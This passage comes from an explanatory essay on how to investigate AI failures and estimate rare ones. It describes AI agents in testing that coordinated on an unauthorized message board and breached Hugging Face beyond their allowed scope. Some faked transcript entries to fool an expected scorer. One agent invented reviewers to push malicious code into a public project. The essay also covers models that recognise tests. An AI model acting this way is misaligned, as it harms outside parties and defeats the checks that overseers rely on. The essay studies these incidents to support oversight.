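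The team tested every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. Yet version 0.43, released on 1 October, had a fault that an outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, isolated only in January 2026. By his account, a security change had removed settings that programs started by Codex used to find their software libraries. Those programs could then load the wrong library and run far more slowly, often without an error message. OpenAI's tests may have missed the fault because they did not depend on those settings. On 8 January, Fitch supplied a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

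Anthropic received another wave of complaints in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces them to three changes in its products and says the weights and serving software were unaffected. On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default. On 26 March it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

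Only the second of these was a software fault. The other two worked as Anthropic intended but had side effects it had misjudged, so comparing the serving software with a reference would not have revealed a problem. Engineers tested the shorter answers by removing one line of the instructions at a time, the closest equivalent to replacing one part of a machine.

The forgetting bug was hard to reproduce because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accused the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, so "silently" is unfair there, but it fits the delay in explaining the rest. Anthropic has since arranged for more staff to use the exact version customers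 get, as OpenAI did during the Codex inquiry.

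## AI agents in 2026: reading the transcripts and rerunning the task

The complaints about Claude and Codex mostly concerned poor answers. An AI agent, a language model that works through a long task by running commands and reading the results, can also do damage. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Their instructions were to exploit one specified flaw in a test program and did not permit attacks on anyone else.

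Each agent left a transcript of its commands, the results and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Unlike flight recorder data, these transcripts included stated reasons for the actions they recorded.

### What the investigators received

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to work at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research for six days between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

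OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

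OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler search for any mention of the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

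The team repeated its test on the larger set. It traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact command that had sent them, and six more to an agent in the set. METR concluded that the agents in the set had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with almost 5% of the activity being missing from the set. But the check exposed a serious gap in the first selection, and the staff who chose which logs to save at Machynlleth had no similar check.

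The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test these estimates, they hid known times and predicted each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to follow the attack over several days, but not always to establish which of two agents acted first.

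### Delegating the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to warn a human. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

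The analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data behind an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a disguised code change, submitted with stolen credentials, without making clear that it was malicious.

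GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it could detect such a lie. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the transcripts would help reveal any bias shared by every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers to their test. "Motivated" here refers to the purpose an agent gave in its written reasoning.

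The analysis agents labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several labels:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents had to pick one main motive for each agent in the sample, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The sample covers agents that joined the attack once it was under way, so it provides little evidence about the few that started it.

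Better evidence is that, within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. To an agent that believed this, details of the scorer were much more useful than another copy of the answer.

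The belief was false. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator with only network logs would have seen the agents attack a company for no apparent reason, since they already had the answers. The belief that explained the attack was recorded in the agents' written reasoning.

### How far to trust written reasoning

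Research is mixed on how reliably a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. METR responded in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When the hints were too complicated to use without working through them, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them.

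Attacking a company over several days is a complicated task, so the transcripts are good evidence of what the agents planned, but weaker evidence of why the model favored those plans. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Such training could affect an agent's behavior even if the agent has no record of it.

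The agents also tried to falsify the record, which no failed part in the mechanical cases could do. Because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, they developed ways to make a transcript show a false command or result. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

A search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning, apparently because the agents assumed the scorer would not read it. In this inquiry, the reasoning was therefore less likely to have been tampered with than the list of commands, but a model that expected someone to read its reasoning might behave differently.

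### Messages that returned after a reset

The investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Even with the model, repeating the whole event would have meant running thousands of agents whose messages affected one another. A more practical experiment would be to restore one agent to the point just before it joined the attack and generate its next steps many times, with and without the other agents' messages. If it joined in 80 of 100 runs with the messages and 5 of 100 without them, the messages' influence would be clear.

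The agents' use of a message board had already been roughly reproduced during the original events. Agents were using a board by 26 June. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and on 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which OpenAI said erased the messages. Testing restarted on 7 July. By the following afternoon agents were exchanging messages again on a new board, and that night an agent that did not know about it started another, which became the main one.

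Agents had therefore started twice from an empty system without copying each other. This suggests a shared cause, such as the test conditions or the model's training, and makes one unusual agent an unlikely explanation. Erasing the messages did not change the model's weights. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized boards in training since May.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

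Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident while comparing two simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attacked the networks over 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

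AISI ran similar tasks many times, so it could count how often the behaviour occurred, although it was not trying to reproduce an earlier failure. The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The combined rate describes none of the models. AISI's figures imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
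|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the total might have been nearer 21%. The total also combines runs from two networks, and some of those runs used faulty prompts that led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

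Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that one run does not affect another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one. To estimate how often the behaviour starts on its own, AISI would have to remove whatever each agent left behind before starting the next run.

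The transcripts also did not establish whether the agents knew that their targets were real, which AISI describes as uncertain in its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the most serious case, a summary of the agent's reasoning shows it planning to delay a fake reviewer's comment so that the comment would look independent. This is strong evidence of a plan to mislead, but an agent that believed the whole exercise was a simulation could have written the same plan.

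### Which agent, and which step?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find the cause of a failure in a long transcript. They collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step was the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

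The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the step is harder partly because a log may contain many steps but only a few agents, and partly because a mistake can look reasonable until its effects appear much later. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) prompted a model to work out what would have happened if a step had been different, and reported that this raised step accuracy to about 47% on logs from automatically generated systems and 29% on logs from hand-built ones. An investigator could use such a tool to decide where to read first, but could not rely on its answer.

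The Hugging Face attack also does not fit the definition well. One agent started the main board, another found working credentials, and others coordinated the attack. Tracing a message to its author is much easier than showing that the attack depended on that author. Correcting any one of these agents might have changed little, because another board already existed and hundreds of agents were looking for ways to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack.

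### Prompt, tools, test environment and training

Investigators can state the cause of an agent's behaviour at several levels, and more than one can be correct:

| Level | OpenAI's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Allowed only one route to the answer | Gave no rules for using the internet; sometimes implied that no permitted solution existed |
| Tools | A shared service let agents exchange messages; filters against hacking were off | Open internet access; filters against hacking were off |
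| Test environment | An estimated 30% to 40% of tasks were impossible; some agents ran for days | A hard task, with no monitoring designed to watch the runs live |
| Training | Taught agents to collaborate in certain cases; effect not investigated | Effect not established |

Engineers can test a cause at one level by changing it, keeping the other levels the same and rerunning the task. AISI had part of such a comparison. Some agents acted improperly even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task, so the behaviour did not require the faulty prompt, though the prompt may have made it more common. The prompt named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not tell agents what they could do on the open internet.

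A clearer prompt would probably not have been enough to stop the agents at OpenAI, because they often wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". The impossible tasks are a more convincing contributing cause than an unclear prompt, because agents given such tasks had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. But they do not explain why agents continued after noting that they had no permission.

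OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report (2026) describes planned changes to network security, monitoring, the data used in early training, and the later reinforcement learning stage, which rewards a model for successful behaviour.

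Making several changes at once is a sensible way to prevent another failure, but it makes the cause harder to identify. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that its next model, trained with several of these changes, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI says the tests included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Even if the improvement is real, it does not show which change produced it, just as the Eastwind mechanics could not tell which of the three parts they had replaced was at fault.

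The training level is the least understood, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. To link the behaviour to particular runs, investigators would need to test versions of the model saved at different points in training on the same task and see when the behaviour appeared.

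### Who can demand the records

The NTSB chooses its own questions, can subpoena evidence and can publish without a company's approval. METR worked by invitation and agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely matched questions METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But OpenAI set the dates, allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, and could remove anything not already public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that the outside inquiry covered a narrow period.

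METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions about wording. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued that companies should grant outsiders NTSB-style access and editorial independence, or be required to by law.

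The commenter is right about independence, although OpenAI cooperated more than its terms required. It extended the visit from two days to six and supplied the larger set of transcripts after METR showed that the first set was incomplete. If OpenAI had been less willing, the inquiry would have ended with less than half of the evidence.

The main AI laws require companies to report incidents but do not create an investigative body like the NTSB. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

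SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either way.

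The EU's AI Act does more to enable investigation. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers, which let it demand documents and request access to a model to evaluate it. An investigator with access to OpenAI's encrypted research model could run the experiment that METR was unable to run.

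## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

AISI's agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, which was often enough to estimate the rate by counting. Aircraft, cars and language models with millions of users need failure rates thousands or millions of times lower. At such rates, a test of practical length will probably end without a failure, so engineers have to estimate the rate in some other way.

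### The limits of plain testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to measure a program's failure rate by running it and waiting for failures. They started from a requirement that life-critical software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

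Some developers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the drop in failure rate as engineers correct each fault. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program had failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. The trend implied that the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

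Running several separately written versions of a program does not solve the problem either, because no practical experiment can show that they fail independently at such low rates. The main exception is a system that acts rarely. If it receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing the same requirement takes about 16 months.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked the same question about automated cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, *n* miles without a death give a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the death rate. Setting that bound equal to the human rate gives the distance required:

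3/*n* = 1.09/100,000,000

*n* = 3 × 100,000,000/1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Even if the cars were twice as safe as human drivers, they would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show it, and even a test that long would fail to show it half the time.

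Fleets have grown since 2016. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA attributed to Waymo in October 2025, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, and 5 billion miles would take 48 years. But those cars were already carrying the public, and Waymo kept changing their software. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the new version only if the two versions behave alike. Plain testing works much better for common harms. Reported injuries occur about 77 times per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

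### Importance sampling

Engineers can get more failures from the same number of tests by choosing harder conditions on purpose and then correcting for the choice. This is called importance sampling. Each failure counts in proportion to how often its conditions occur in real use, divided by how often they occur in the test:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × sum over all failures of (true probability ÷ sampling probability)

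Here *N* is the number of tests. Suppose a simulated car fails only when the sun is low and the road is wet. Those conditions occur in one drive in 1,000, and the car then fails one time in 100, so the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If engineers simulate 2,000 ordinary drives, they have only a 2% chance of seeing a failure. Instead they give half of the 2,000 drives a low sun and a wet road, and see about ten failures. These conditions make up 0.001 of real driving and 0.5 of the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002:

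10 × 0.002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The method gives the right answer here because the engineers knew where the failures were. Suppose snow hides the lane markings in one drive in 10,000, and the car also fails in half of those drives. The snow adds 5 failures per 100,000 drives, bringing the true rate to 6 in 100,000. The engineers do not know that snow causes failures, so it appears only by chance among the 1,000 ordinary drives in their test. About 95% of the time they will see no snow failure and will again report 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate.

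In the other 5% of tests, a snow failure occurs. It has a weight of about 2, because the test included ordinary drives half as often as real use does, and it raises the estimate to roughly 100 in 100,000, about 17 times too high. Over many tests, the low and high estimates average out to the true rate, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But engineers usually run only one test, which will nearly always give an estimate that is too low, supported by ten consistent failures.

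If the engineers had left out ordinary drives, the snow could never have appeared, and more tests would have produced a more precise but still wrong estimate. Including ordinary conditions in the mixture also limits how much weight any single failure can have in the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure rate.

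Automatic methods for choosing the hard conditions can make the same mistake as the engineers. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. Such methods easily overlook the third, which biases their estimate. The researchers could check the answer because they had also run 100 million plain simulations, which is seldom possible with a real system.

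### Adaptive stress testing

When engineers don't know which conditions cause failures, they can search for those conditions. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as wind or the actions of other vehicles, and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. It looks for likely sequences because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough; for example, no automated car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment.

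Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. In their simulator, two pilots could change speed, climb rate or heading as the encounter unfolded, and a statistical model based on US radar data gave the probability of each change. The search algorithm chose the changes and scored each complete sequence in three parts:

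- a reward if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision;
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between them if they did not;
- the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the changes.

The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because a close miss scores better than a wide one. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a near collision, the most probable one scores highest.

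The team searched 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the simulated pilot responded to the first instruction, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time. An engineer could learn from this that altitude crossings during the response delay are dangerous. The team reported its findings to the developers.

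The algorithm picked the pilots' manoeuvres to cause failures, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate. In nearly six million simulated encounters without such a search, another version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The search also doesn't prove that the other 82 encounters were safe, because it may have missed a possible failure.

The team also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel and searched for disturbances that made ACAS X fail but not TCAS. Engineers could use the same comparison to find failures introduced by a software update.

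Adaptive stress testing might have found the fault in the A330's filter if the engineers had let the algorithm insert false readings, since two spikes 1.2 seconds apart are a short sequence to find. But the method looks for the failure that is most likely according to a model of disturbances, and a model based on experience before Qantas 72 would have made repeated spikes extremely improbable or left them out.

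### Learning from weaker versions

A search for aircraft collisions can use the distance between two aircraft to measure how close it is to a failure. Many failures have no such measure, because the system either works or does not. For learned controllers, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, guided the search with earlier versions of the controller produced during training. These versions fail much more often, and if they fail in situations similar to those where the finished controller fails, their failures indicate where it is weak.

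The DeepMind researchers trained controllers for two simulated tasks. One controller drove a car around randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The other kept a jointed humanoid figure standing from random starting poses. The finished humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts, after training on fewer than 300,000. Random testing would therefore have needed more attempts than training did to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

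They trained a second neural network on the records of earlier versions, to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictions to choose conditions for importance sampling. The median results, with the estimates required to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, were:

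| Task | Random tests to find one failure | Guided tests to find one failure | Random tests to estimate the rate | Guided tests to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictions reduced the testing needed to find a failure about 200-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate only 14-fold and 34-fold. The reduction was smaller for the rate because estimating it requires a fair sample of all the bad starting conditions, while finding a failure requires only one.

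Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the approach is insufficient if the finished controller's failures are unlike those of its earlier versions. They illustrated the risk with a simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid controller had learned to handle those conditions and passed every test, but it still failed under others. As a safeguard, they suggested running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

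Researchers now use similar methods on more capable robots. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Random testing would need about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures, so the researchers used importance sampling and gave every scenario some chance of being sampled. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Their search favoured scenes that were both risky and different from those already tried, and it found up to 29.7% more failures than some of the methods they compared it with. Searching varied scenes makes it less likely that a type of failure will be missed, but the number of failures found this way does not show how often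 the models fail.

### Rare answers from language models

Language models suit importance sampling unusually well because they assign a probability to every token. Researchers with access to those probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any complete answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed why a single answer per question is a poor test. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta. When they generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at each step, the model gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave harmful help at least once on 74% of the requests.

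To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is not a reliable estimate for another.

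Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained the weights of a copy of the model to make the rare event more common while keeping the copy close to the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs did not need examples of the failure to start. It was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included, for events rarer than one in 10 million in their most easily checked setting. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

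These are impressive results for very rare events, but the two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers could verify the events' true probabilities. Long tasks are harder because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If the copy differs from the original by only 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long.

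Another approach divides a rare event into more common steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. It collects the more severe cases, searches around them for worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, five steps with a probability of one in ten each give an overall probability of one in 100,000. The estimates for 12 models varied substantially with the set of prompts the researchers treated as normal use.

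### Forecasting from the extreme tail

All these methods estimate how often a failure occurs in a given set of conditions. A company about to release a language model also needs to know what will happen when the model receives far more requests than were tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this from a small test.

For each query, the researchers measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail, because two queries may both produce a refusal when tried once even if one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance. In most of their tests, they took the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which let them measure values far too small to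 find by sampling.

They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If *p* is a query's elicitation probability, its score is:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The researchers assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. The theory makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, they read off the score that a share 1/*n* of queries should exceed.

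In a simplified example that uses two points instead of ten, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. The forecast is sensitive to the highest measured probabilities. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 0.03%, roughly 50 times lower. Fitting ten points reduces the influence of any one of them, but ten is still a small number to extrapolate from.

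The researchers tested the method on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Fitting a bell-shaped curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, and a low forecast is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

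They also forecast the combined risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of *n* queries once. This risk can be high even if each query alone is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In a separate test of multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the method's estimate of the worst probability was off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured the bad action on any test query. The method is therefore useful for warning that failures are likely at a larger scale even when a test finds none, but its estimates are too imprecise to treat as exact rates.

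### When use differs from the test

The forecast assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues stated this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Real queries can drift from the test set because people who want harmful answers will change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, or a few thousand times for the combined risk, and nobody has checked the straight-line forecast against billions of real queries.

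A test set taken from actual use reduces the first problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and had a new model write the next reply. The researchers compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

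The method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less came from changes in what users asked. The simulation gave the new model the right kind of question but not quite the right conditions, as a bench test does when it applies the right voltage to a unit that is colder than it would be in service.

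The method is also limited to fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 33,000. A model that handles billions of queries could fail many thousands of times at a rate below that threshold.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a cracked joint, a language model may detect that a test scenario looks artificial and behave differently because of it. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, but never when it detects a test, the measured rate will be one in 10,000 if it detects 90% of tests and zero if it detects them all.

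Importance sampling and tail forecasts do not correct this error, because they estimate behaviour under the test's own prompts, and more samples only make that estimate more precise. The error can also go the other way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they knew that something would score them, so recognizing the test probably made their behaviour worse.

Research has not settled how much a model's sense of being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing this internal sense altered safety-related behaviour by varying amounts and in different directions. It also cites an experiment on open reasoning models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open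 models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Developers often check for the problem by counting how often a model writes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in their replayed conversations was close to the rate in real use, and much lower than in traditional tests. That is a good reason to prefer replayed conversations, but the count misses whatever a model does not write down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the same kind of count, cautions that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

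Realistic conversations also cannot cover every risk. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some failures could occur only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect that it is being tested, even if the details are realistic.

### What an investigator can use

After a single unexplained failure, these methods can suggest possible triggers and estimate how often each would cause a failure, which helps an investigator compare explanations. Suppose a warehouse robot falls once, and a search in simulation finds two possible causes. A wet patch on the floor would cause a fall in one run in 100,000, and a delayed sensor reading would cause one in a million. If these are the only candidates, the odds favour the wet floor ten to one before anyone looks at the records.

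The records can reverse those odds. Suppose the robot's log has a gap in its sensor readings, and such a gap appears in 90% of falls caused by a delayed reading but only 1% of those caused by a wet floor. The gap is 90 times more likely if a delayed reading caused the fall, so the odds shift from ten to one for the wet floor to nine to one for the delayed reading, a probability of 90%. If someone had overwritten the log, as happened at Machynlleth, the odds would stay at ten to one and the investigator would wrongly favour the wet floor.

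A rate describes many runs, so the rarer of the two triggers may still have caused any one fall. Like the jammed valve in the 737 tests, the simulated fall shows only that a mechanism can cause the failure. The 90% would also be too high if the search had missed a third trigger that often leaves a gap in the log.

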